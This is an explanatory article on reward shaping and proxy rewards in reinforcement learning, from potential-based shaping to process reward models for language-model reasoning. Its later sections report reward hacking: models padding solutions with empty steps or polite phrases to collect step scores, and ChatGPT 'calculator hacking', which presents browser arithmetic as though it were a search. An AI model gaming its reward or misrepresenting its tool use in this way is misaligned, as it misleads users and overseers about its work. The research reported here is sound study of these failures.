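*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for a simple learner, a potential acts as a first guess about how good each state is. Such a learner keeps a table with an estimate of $Q$ for every state and action, and corrects one entry after each step. Suppose one agent starts with a table of zeros and receives $F$ in addition to the base reward, while another receives only the base reward but starts with $\Phi(s)$ in each entry for state $s$. Given the same experiences, both make the same corrections. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as the choice depends only on differences between the values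 of actions in the current state.

An agent needs time to overcome a badly chosen potential. Suppose the potential is the negative straight-line distance to the goal, and a dead end lies right behind the goal's back wall. The potential will draw the agent into the dead end, and to get out, the agent must learn that giving up potential is worthwhile. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University, warns that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but adds that the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. This is reassuring only if training continues long enough to undo the mistake.

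When several agents learn together, potential shaping can affect which policies they learn, even with unlimited training. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Lu and colleagues and, independently, Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that potential shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. But a game can have both good and poor equilibria, and Devlin and Kudenko found in experiments that shaping alters how the agents explore and can therefore change which equilibrium they reach. A good potential makes the better equilibrium more likely, but the theorem does not rule out a bad potential making it less likely.

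### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the potential also carries a time:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent is in $s$ and $s'$. The telescoping argument needs only that the number credited on arrival is the number deducted on departure. If the designer raised the potential of a state while the agent was standing in it, and charged the new value when it left, the two terms would no longer cancel.

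Advice about actions is harder to fit into this form. An expert may want to reward a particular action in two neighbouring states. If the potential of that action is 1 in both, moving from one to the other gives $1 - 1 = 0$ without discounting, and the advice disappears. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore start from any reward $R^\dagger$ that expresses the advice and let a second learning process find the potential. This process learns the values of states and actions under the *negative* of the advice, and its current estimates serve as $\Phi(s,a)$. Once they have settled, they satisfy

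$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s',a')\big]$$

Rearranging this shows that $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals $R^\dagger(s,a)$ on average, so the agent receives the expert's intended advice as a potential difference.

This equality also means that an agent whose shaping reward equals the advice on average learns the values of the base reward plus the advice, which is naive shaping again. To recover the original optimum, it would have to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back when it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues prescribe a correction, but it uses the potential's initial values, which they set to zero, so it has no effect in practice. Their sum starts at the first step, but for a decision later in training, the leftover term is the potential at that moment, which differs between actions. A potential that depends only on state and time avoids this problem because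 it shifts the values of all actions in a state equally.

The method nevertheless did well in experiments by Harutyunyan and colleagues. They tested it on the grid where the naive bonus had led the agent in circles, and on a cart that must keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. The advice for the cart was to push in the direction the pole leans. Over 50 runs of 100 attempts each, the agent with the learned potential balanced the pole reliably after about 30 attempts, sooner than any alternative. A plain bonus for following the advice did less harm here than on the grid. They point out that getting stuck in a cycle of rewards can be good when the task is to keep going for as long as possible.

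Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, are another poor fit for a fixed potential. The bonus for a state depends on what the agent has already seen, and is often computed by a neural network that is still training. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that such bonuses can inadvertently change the set of optimal policies, and that earlier work on potential shaping did not apply to many of them. The telescoping sum indicates that a safe version would have to subtract, by the end of an episode, all the bonus reward it had added, except for an amount that the agent's choices can't influence.

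### A running humanoid

Parr tells students in his slides that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping". Robotics seems to have been an exception. Jeon, Heim and colleagues report in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that most successful work on robots has used direct shaping, which rewards the robot for as long as it stays in a desirable state. Earlier tests of potential shaping mostly involved grids and other small problems. Jeon and colleagues compared both kinds of shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot with ten leg joints that the agent controlled.

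The base reward mainly encouraged moving and turning at the commanded speed, with penalties for jerky movement, high torque and falling over. Three shaping terms encouraged an upright body, a hip height close to 0.6 metres and a symmetrical leg posture. Jeon and colleagues trained ten agents with the base reward alone, ten with the shaping terms added directly and ten with the same terms used as potentials. They scored all the agents on the base reward, so shaping rewards did not count towards the score.

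All three versions reached similar scores, though the agents with potentials learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher. The speed-ups on grids were much larger, perhaps because base rewards there are often sparse, whereas this robot received feedback on its speed at every step.

The clearer advantage of potentials was consistency. The variance of the final scores across the ten runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct shaping and 2.025 with the base reward alone. Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The agents with potentials performed much the same over most of this range, but those with large direct rewards sacrificed the running task to collect them. The reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a running robot has to lean into turns and its torso naturally sways. Even at the tuned weights,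 direct shaping held the body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' target, while the agents with potentials settled at 0.639 metres.

Both kinds of shaping also corrected the robot's gait. With the base reward alone, agents tended to run with their legs turned inward, probably because this kept them from falling early in training, and they often fell in fast turns. A potential can't change which policy is optimal, so it more likely steered the agents away from a poor habit they would otherwise have learned early and kept. Here the gap between the theorem and actual training helped the designers.

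The benchmark did not use the exact formula, however. Training became unstable with $\gamma$ inside the shaping term, so Jeon and colleagues set it to 1 there and kept the agent's discount factor at 0.99. The instability may arise because the correct term can penalize progress. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a step that raises the potential from 100 to 100.5 earns $0.99 \times 100.5 - 100 = -0.505$. Such penalties balance out over a whole journey, but they may mislead a learner that sees only short stretches.

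Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this change gives up strict policy invariance. How much it gives up follows from rewriting the term they used:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is harmless. The rest directly rewards being in a high-potential state, at 1% of the potential when $\gamma = 0.99$. For the upright posture, the tuned weight was 5 in the direct version and 1 in the potential version, so the leftover direct reward was one five-hundredth of the reward in the direct version. That is probably too small to matter at the tuned weights, but it grows in proportion to the potential, and a designer who scales the potential up far enough will in effect be using direct shaping again.

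## Agents that satisfy a stand-in for the task

The agents in the following cases meet the condition written into the reward without going in circles, but the condition leaves out something the designer cared about.

### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. A reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise was too sparse for the arm to learn anything, so they added rewards for the stages of the task. At each step, the arm earned 0.125 if its fingers were around the brick, 0.25 if it had grasped the brick, and 1 if the bricks were stacked.

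Popov and colleagues used height as the sign of a grasp, reasoning that a brick at least 3 centimetres above the table had to be in the gripper. But in one version they calculated the reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. They mention this in half a sentence and show it in a video, but don't say how many agents did it. Krakovna and colleagues identify the point as the underside, which rises when the brick turns over. The reward that Popov and colleagues list is a fixed amount above a threshold, so raising the underside further after the flip earned nothing more, although Krakovna and colleagues' retelling gives the impression that it did.

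The reward measured the height of one face of the brick but not whether the gripper was holding the brick. The direct fix is to measure height from a point that flipping does not raise. Krakovna and colleagues suggest describing the finished stack more fully, by also requiring that the top face be above the underside and that the underside line up with the top of the other brick. They warn that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. Defining the grasping reward as a potential difference would have kept stacking optimal, but it would still have misled the arm about how to grasp.

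Popov and colleagues also report two less discussed failures. In one, the arm lifted the brick with a grip unsuitable for stacking, which could not be detected from the brick's height. In the other, it held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward. This second failure isn't strictly a loophole, since stacked bricks earn four times as much per step. Suppose that 100 steps remain and that an attempt to stack takes ten steps without reward. Holding on earns 25, a successful attempt earns 90, and a failed one earns nothing. Trying is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time, far more often than a beginner would. In the final design, the reward for a held brick rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the brick approaches its place on the stack. Without this extra stage, an arm that started every episode with both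 bricks on the table never learned the whole task.

In another approach, Popov and colleagues dropped the intermediate rewards and started each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already stack. Every agent learned the task from a reward for stacked bricks alone within a million steps, which is less than an hour of running time on 16 simulated robots. This removes the stand-in, but it requires a trained controller or a human demonstrator. Starting some attempts with the brick already in the gripper was not enough.

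### A grasp judged from one camera angle

A designer can ask people whether they see a grasp instead of writing a condition for one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and trained a reward model on their choices. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's post on the research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers had spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

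The post also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The judges compared how the scene looked from one angle, not whether the gripper was at the same depth as the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth, and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. The post says such policies "trick the evaluators", but training can produce them without any intent to deceive, as long as the robot comes across the pose and people prefer it. A vision model scoring the same images would face the same ambiguity.

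More comparisons would not have helped here, because people would have kept making the same mistake. They did help in the video game Pong. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model using only comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. In this test a program chose the better clip according to the real game score, so human error was not the cause. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips. Collecting comparisons throughout training fixed the problem, because the reward model then also learned from the agent's newer behaviour.

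### Less steering, slower laps

A stand-in can also help with the task, but less than other additions to the reward would. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, trained a simulated model car with a reward of 1 for completing a lap and −1 for crashing, and compared several additions to it. One was a small penalty at each step proportional to the steering angle, because the fastest line around a track usually bends as little as possible. On an empty track, the car took 9.8 seconds per lap with this penalty, 10.7 seconds with no addition and 8.5 seconds with the two best additions. The steering penalty led to the slowest laps of all the additions because the car stayed in the middle of the track and took the corners poorly.

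Evans and colleagues explain that the agent appeared to minimise steering in each step. The form of the penalty probably contributed. At the same speed, steering at 30 degrees for ten steps turns a car about as far as steering at 15 degrees for twenty steps. The angles add up to 300 degrees in both cases, so the penalty does not favour the wide, gentle curve that racing drivers prefer. A penalty on the square of the angle would be twice as large for the sharp turn as for the gentle one.

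Evans and colleagues instead tried rewarding speed along a precalculated racing line and penalising distance from it, and this was one of the two best additions. With obstacles on the track, the car took 8.8 seconds per lap with this reward and 10.2 with the steering penalty, but it completed slightly fewer laps (94.3% against 97.0%). All of these results come from one track.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

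In mazes where the only reward is at the goal, designers sometimes add a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar places. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used a second network to predict what the agent would see next, and rewarded the agent for surprise:

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current view, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ turns a view into a more compact description. As the network gets better at predicting a familiar corridor, the bonus there shrinks, and the agent can earn more elsewhere. In a maze with nine rooms, agents without the bonus never found the goal, while agents with it typically learned to reach it every time.

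The bonus measures unpredictability, but the designer wants the agent to explore new places. Suppose the maze contains a television that switches to one of 30 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect predictor can give the next channel a probability of only 1/30, so the agent earns $\log 30$, or about 3.4, for every press, however long it has been watching, and 0 for visiting a corridor that the network has fully learned.

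Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. The researchers had not seen this problem in their game experiments and built the television to demonstrate it.

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) retell the result more strongly, with an agent that switches channels forever. An unplanned case also arose in their own experiments, where they trained agents in 3D mazes with the simulator's standard actions, which include firing a weapon. An agent with a surprise bonus learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, because the shots produced images that were hard to predict.

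Savinov and colleagues propose measuring novelty by effort instead of surprise. The agent stores views from the current episode in memory, and a network estimates whether the agent could reach the current view from any of them within a few steps. Only a view that takes longer to reach counts as new. Changing the channel or firing takes a single step, so neither earns a novelty bonus any longer.

The table shows averages over 30 runs per method. The first two columns give the reward for reaching goals in two difficult kinds of maze, at 10 per goal. The other two show how much ground the agents covered when there was no goal. The bonus in the last row uses the agent's true position, which the other methods do not have.

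| Bonus | Distant goal | Goal behind doors | Ground covered | Ground covered, no firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 | 217 |
| Surprise | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 | 87 |
| Effort, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 | 492 |
| Effort, network trained alongside the agent | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 | 457 |
| New grid cells visited | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 | 795 |

With a goal in the maze, the surprise bonus was still slightly better than no bonus. Without a goal, agents trained with the bonus covered less than half as much ground as agents without it. Removing the firing action blocked one source of surprise but left others to exploit, and it hardly helped. After watching the videos, Savinov and colleagues suspected that the agents now stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view the most. Changing the measure worked whether or not agents could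 fire.

Even a perfect measure of exploration is a stand-in for the task. In another task, agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The bonus for new grid cells reduced the average score from 9.41 to 8.97, because the agent sometimes ran around too much and missed some good objects.

Other researchers have kept the surprise bonus and tried to remove the effect of noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates how much of a prediction error comes from randomness and discounts that part. In small grid worlds, a television hardly affected agents with this bonus, but agents with an ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer states. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) placed a curious agent in a maze with four randomly moving blocks. The agent rarely got beyond the second block, while a variant designed for random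 environments explored the whole maze. The agent had no button to press in this maze, so watching something unpredictable can be enough to trap it.

A popular alternative, random network distillation (RND), rewards the agent for views on which it can't yet predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. That output depends only on the present view, so in principle it doesn't matter if the next view is random. RND did explore the whole maze with the moving blocks. But *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested it in a maze where the agent could look at a screen of white noise at any time, and the agent earned the highest bonus for looking at the noise. Adding a memory of past surprises made the screen less attractive to the agent but didn't solve the problem. The bonus probably doesn't fade because white noise never repeats.

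In a more recent test, noise took up much of the agents' time but only modestly reduced their success. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a random number to the agent's observations in one room of a four-room maze. Agents with RND spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as agents trained with SGCRL, a method that directs the agent towards a goal without a novelty bonus. However, the success rate fell by only about 11% with RND, from a base of 90%, and by about 8% with SGCRL, from 98%.

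### Thirty people write a reward

Most of these cases are single incidents or set-ups built to expose a weakness. The hungry-creature experiment by Booth and colleagues shows how often people write a faulty reward when the task isn't designed to elicit one. The researchers judged each reward by the policy that scores highest under it, so they could tell a faulty reward from a poorly trained agent, which is rarely possible with anecdotes.

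The creature lived for 200 steps and had a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty at each step. The food and water had 12 possible layouts. Of the submitted rewards, 83% were correct on the easier layouts, where food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were correct when food and water were as far apart as possible.

The length of the walk explains much of the difference. On the study's smaller grid, the walk from water to food took three steps on the easiest layout and nine on the hardest. The creature therefore had a $0.9^3$, or 73%, chance of reaching food before thirst returned on the easiest layout, and a $0.9^9$, or 39%, chance on the hardest. A reward for being hungry but not thirsty may do no harm when most trips succeed, but the creature can earn more by staying at the water when most trips fail.

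One participant recognised this danger, remarking that with a positive reward for that state the creature would rather collect rewards at the water than look for food. The participant still gave that state a reward of 0.5, and the reward function failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Trial and error was unlikely to expose such mistakes reliably, because the program picked the corners at random for each new agent, and two out of three layouts had food and water in adjacent corners, where most faulty rewards worked.

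Most people nevertheless design rewards by trial and error. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward this way. Participants in the experiment tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Half of them pointed out a specific error at least once before changing a reward, but others guessed, including one who gave a state "some arbitrary small value".

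Trial and error can also produce a reward that describes the task correctly but suits only one learning algorithm or one group of settings. To measure this, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the creature avoided hunger during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings agreed at only 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8. Some disagreement is expected because a different discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did for the circling car. But changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience changes the agent's estimates, does not affect which policy is best, and it still gave an agreement of only 0.11.

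A comparison of four learning algorithms, using 107 rewards participants wrote that were all correct on the easier layouts, gave similar results. The highest agreement between any two algorithms' rankings of the rewards was 0.25, and for four of the six pairs it was close to zero. Each ranking was based on only ten runs per reward, so chance differences between runs probably lowered these figures somewhat.

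With the most extreme reward, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, while those trained with the A2C algorithm averaged 107. Booth and colleagues repeated this test 30 times and estimated the DDQN average at between 94,790 and 182,944. They had picked this reward for its unusually large difference, so a drop is to be expected. The estimate for A2C was still no higher than 59,114, so the difference between the algorithms was real.

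Booth and colleagues also looked for this kind of overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked on the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. A difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or only four steps per episode, counted as clearly better, but some differences were much larger. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 under DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The test ignored the algorithm and settings that each participant had chosen, so it shows that these final rewards transferred badly, but not that they had been the better choice under the participants' own settings.

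Booth and colleagues warn that such rewards can distort research on algorithms. Researchers often remove one component of an algorithm to measure how much it contributes. If they tuned the reward for the complete algorithm, a drop in performance may mean only that the reward no longer fits.

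## Language models rewarded for steps and tool calls

To reward a language model for each step of a solution as well as for the final answer, developers train a process reward model. This network takes the problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), these models are usually trained to classify steps as correct or incorrect. The score is then typically an estimate of the probability that the step is correct.

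The labels for this training can come from people or from a program. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a program in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. For each step in a sample solution, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight continuations, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. This test is lenient because a model that can finish the problem from a given point only 30% of the time still has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. A useless but harmless step will therefore usually pass.

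The simplest way to train on these scores is to add them up. If a solution has $K$ steps with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, and $C$ is the reward for a correct final answer, the model receives

$$\alpha\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K) + C$$

minus the usual KL penalty, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the step scores. Suppose that $\alpha$ and the reward for a correct answer are both 1. Five useful steps that score 0.9 each and lead to the right answer earn 5.5. Twenty trivial steps that score 0.9 each and lead nowhere earn 18.

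Rewarding a model for each step has the same flaw as rewarding an agent for reaching a checkpoint on every lap, except that the model doesn't have to return to an earlier state to collect the reward again. Each time it restates the question, that counts as a new step. A penalty for lost progress would not help, because restating the question loses no progress.

### Correct steps that lead nowhere

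Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model solved 24.9% of the problems before training and 30.6% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. When the researchers added step scores to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training questions and got worse in later passes. They weighted a correct answer five times as heavily as a step score, but six extra steps scoring 0.9 each were enough to outweigh it.

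The model's solutions grew longer and broke up into many short steps, eventually single words or emoji. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, one trained model began with "Understand pattern" (score 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96). It then wrote "Solve" (0.93) without having calculated anything, and near the end it wrote "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The return was 146.42, and since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have had well over a hundred steps.

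"Understand pattern" makes no claim that could be wrong, so a network trained to separate correct steps from incorrect ones is unlikely to give it a low score. The scores at the end show a second problem, which is that another step never lowers the total as long as no score can fall below zero. The reward model gave "nothing" only 0.13, but that is still more than the language model would have received by stopping.

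Gao and colleagues tested two ways of penalising length by padding a model's solution in three ways: adding filler lines such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a step from the middle, and repeating the last sentence. With a penalty for each step, solutions with the first two kinds of padding could still score far higher than the original. Dividing the scores by the number of steps failed on the third kind, presumably because the repeated sentence scored well enough to raise the average. Normalising the rewards, another common practice, only delayed the decline in accuracy, which was 29.7% after the second pass and 12.4% after the fifth.

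### Clipping and differencing the scores

Gao and colleagues propose two repairs that limit how much a solution can earn from its steps. The first, which they call Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Clip removes every positive step reward. Steps above the threshold earn zero and steps below it are penalized, so padding can't increase the total reward. The rewards don't telescope, because nothing cancels between one step and the next. Because all steps above the threshold earn the same reward, the learner can't tell which are better. If the threshold is too high, even sound steps are penalized, and a model can reduce its total penalty by writing fewer of them.

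The second repair, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the step after it. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. Adding these differences from step $k$ onwards leaves

$$\alpha\,r_k + C$$

because all the later scores cancel. The return for a step no longer depends on how many steps follow.

Delta's rewards telescope, but with the opposite sign from the potential difference in the 1999 theorem, so a rise in score from 0.5 to 0.8 gives the earlier step −0.3 instead of 0.3. After the terms cancel, each step's credit is its own score, so at any given point a trivial step scored 0.98 still receives more process reward than a useful one scored 0.7. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply. Applying Clip first helps because both steps would score zero with a threshold below 0.7.

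In the experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Clip alone reached 30.3%, Delta alone 30.7% and the combination 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the outcome reward. Gao and colleagues also compared the combination with the outcome reward on five more models with up to 7 billion parameters. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the combination changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.7 percentage points. When the models sampled their answers at random, as chatbots usually do, the gain was between 0.4 and 1.8 points. The repairs reliably prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little.

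### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

One possible reason for the small gain is that correctness is the wrong thing to score. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a model may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer. They would rather reward a step for making a correct answer more likely. To estimate this, they let a second model, the prover, finish the solution many times from before the step and from after it. If $S_k$ is the prover's success rate after step $k$, the step earns

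$$S_k - S_{k-1}$$

so a step that raises the rate from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.2, and restating the question earns about 0.

When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the level $S_k$ rather than the change in it, the model learned to open every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover succeeds about as often after this line as before it, so the line earned a high reward for a chance of success that already existed. This happened in several training runs. Better solutions would have earned more, but training did not find them. The four answers printed in the appendix all go on to attempt the problem, so the main text slightly overstates the failure when it describes such models as producing only rephrasings. One of the four, on the sum of five consecutive integers, is right. Another gives 104,005 as the number of ways to choose four committee members from 25, although the working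 just before it comes to 12,650.

Setlur and colleagues connect their reward to the 1999 paper on potentials. Over a whole solution, the reward telescopes to $S_K - S_0$, where $S_0$ is the prover's initial chance of success and $S_K$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Grześ's rule for episodes that end would require a final potential of zero, but the leftover $S_K$ is harmless here because it only rewards a correct answer a second time.

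The method gives up part of this protection to learn faster. If training credited each step with all the progress that came after it, the sum would reduce to the outcome reward minus an amount the step can't influence, and the model would learn nothing new. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own progress, in addition to the outcome. The model can then learn at once which steps helped, even in a failed solution, but the result depends on whose progress the reward measures.

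Choosing the prover is therefore one of the difficulties. If the prover is the model in training, the step rewards repeat information that the learning algorithm already has. A prover that is too weak or too strong will fail or succeed whichever step it starts from. Suppose that a step raises a model's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3. If the prover can try four times and keep the best answer, its chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, which is a clear signal. With 32 attempts, its chance rises only from 0.97 to almost exactly 1, so the step has little measurable effect.

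In reinforcement learning on two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, this reward gave an accuracy more than 7% higher than outcome rewards alone and needed about a sixth as much training to match them. Surprisingly, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both. The other drawback is the extra computation, because the researchers had to sample many more solutions from intermediate points to train the network that predicts progress. These gains are much larger than those from Clip and Delta, but the two papers used different models, so their results can't be compared directly. The difference in their labels could also matter. Gao and colleagues' labels record whether success is still possible after a step, which is true of most trivial steps, while Setlur and colleagues' labels record how much more likely the step has made success.

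### Counting only the worst step

Process reward models had already proved useful for a different task, choosing the best of several finished answers. Developers often rate each answer by its lowest-scoring step, since a single error can ruin a derivation. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human-labelled steps and used it to pick one of 1,024 answers to each MATH problem. Accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 42.4% for a single answer and 57.4% for a majority vote.

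The same reward model failed badly when its step scores were summed to give the reward. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Unlike the scores in the earlier experiment, these step scores could be negative, so a wrong step could lower the total, but this left a different loophole. In one solution from the training run, three opening steps that set out a plan totaled 2.71, while the six steps that carried it out, some of them wrong, totaled −0.17. The model would have scored more by stopping after the plan, and models trained this way did learn to plan without solving anything.

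Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, they use a smooth approximation that gives low scores most of the weight. The minimum doesn't telescope, but adding steps can't increase it.

With this change, the model trained on step scores alone averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, slightly above the 48.3% of a model trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Training with step scores also took only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. But these figures come from the best version the researchers saved. In every experiment with step scores alone, the model eventually found another loophole, which happened at training step 270 in the main run. It began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday"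 or nothing at all.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the design of the reward model, which scores each step from the text up to that point and so can't take into account that no solution follows. Using the minimum step score probably contributes too, because a polite phrase scored 0.9 then beats an honest attempt with one doubtful step scored 0.4. When no reward depends on the final answer, the honest attempt can't make up the difference.

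Their remedy was to give the model the outcome reward on about 800 of the 8,000 problems. Training then remained stable, and the average rose to 53.3%. Most of the lead over the other two versions comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixture scored 82.5% and both of the others scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three versions average between 45% and 46%. The mixture also led by 2 to 3 points on the two other base models in the study, so it is easier to believe that the mixture helps than that it helps as much as the 53.3% average suggests.

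The same study found two more failures, both unrelated to the choice between sum and minimum. The training algorithm compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, and one version subtracted their average step reward from every step. Answers with more steps lost more reward, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately.

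In the other case, the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores while keeping the outcome reward for some problems. At about step 360, the model began producing long, highly repetitive answers, which the program that checked the final answer still accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from repetitive answers hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition measure did not detect.

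The table applies each rule to the two solutions from the beginning, with a score of 0.9 for every step and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The change in the chance of success is calculated from an assumed starting chance of 0.4 for the prover.

| Rule for the steps | Twenty trivial steps, no answer | Five useful steps, correct answer | Telescopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 5.5 | No |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.9 | 0 | 1 | No |
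| Delta | 0.9 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Change in chance of success | −0.4 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 1.9 | No |

All four repairs give the useful solution a higher reward than the padded one. Only rewarding the change in the chance of success gives the padded solution a negative reward, because the reward falls when the model ends without an answer.

These experiments used small models, and Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 lists process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt. A related model, R1-Zero, learned from rewards for correct final answers. Researchers still use learned rewards, however. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists two sources of reward for reasoning: rules that check the answer or its format, and trained models.

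### A browser used as a calculator

Many chatbots can also call tools, such as a web browser, and a designer might reward these calls to encourage better-researched answers. The log shows whether the model called the browser, but not whether it needed to. If each call earned a bonus of 0.2, a model could collect it by opening the browser for arithmetic it could do unaided. If the designer instead rewarded each call by how much it changed the chance of success, such a call would earn nothing, but measuring that change would require many attempts with and without the call.

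OpenAI found a similar behaviour in ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls it calculator hacking. The model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched, so a user could believe that an answer rests on sources when the model has only done arithmetic. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. The paper classes it as a new form of reward hacking but doesn't identify the reward or anything else in training that caused it. The paper is therefore good evidence that the behaviour occurred, but it provides no evidence that a bonus for tool calls was the cause.

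The paper is mainly about finding such behaviours before release. The researchers take user conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts the known kinds to forecast how often each will occur after release.

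Williams and colleagues report that an audit of this kind would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. They ran the test retrospectively and call the evidence limited because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. They had no second case to test because calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5 series.

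Predicting how often the behaviour would occur proved much harder. The rate was 11.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast a drop to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and the largest error among the 20 behaviours the researchers tracked. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. The researchers revised this forecast after GPT-5.4 was released, but finalised it before anyone on the team looked at the results.

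They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. To check this, they also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, so a change in what users asked could not explain any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates. This gap accounted for most of the total error for the behaviours with the largest errors. They suspect that the simulation generated replies through a different software pipeline from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

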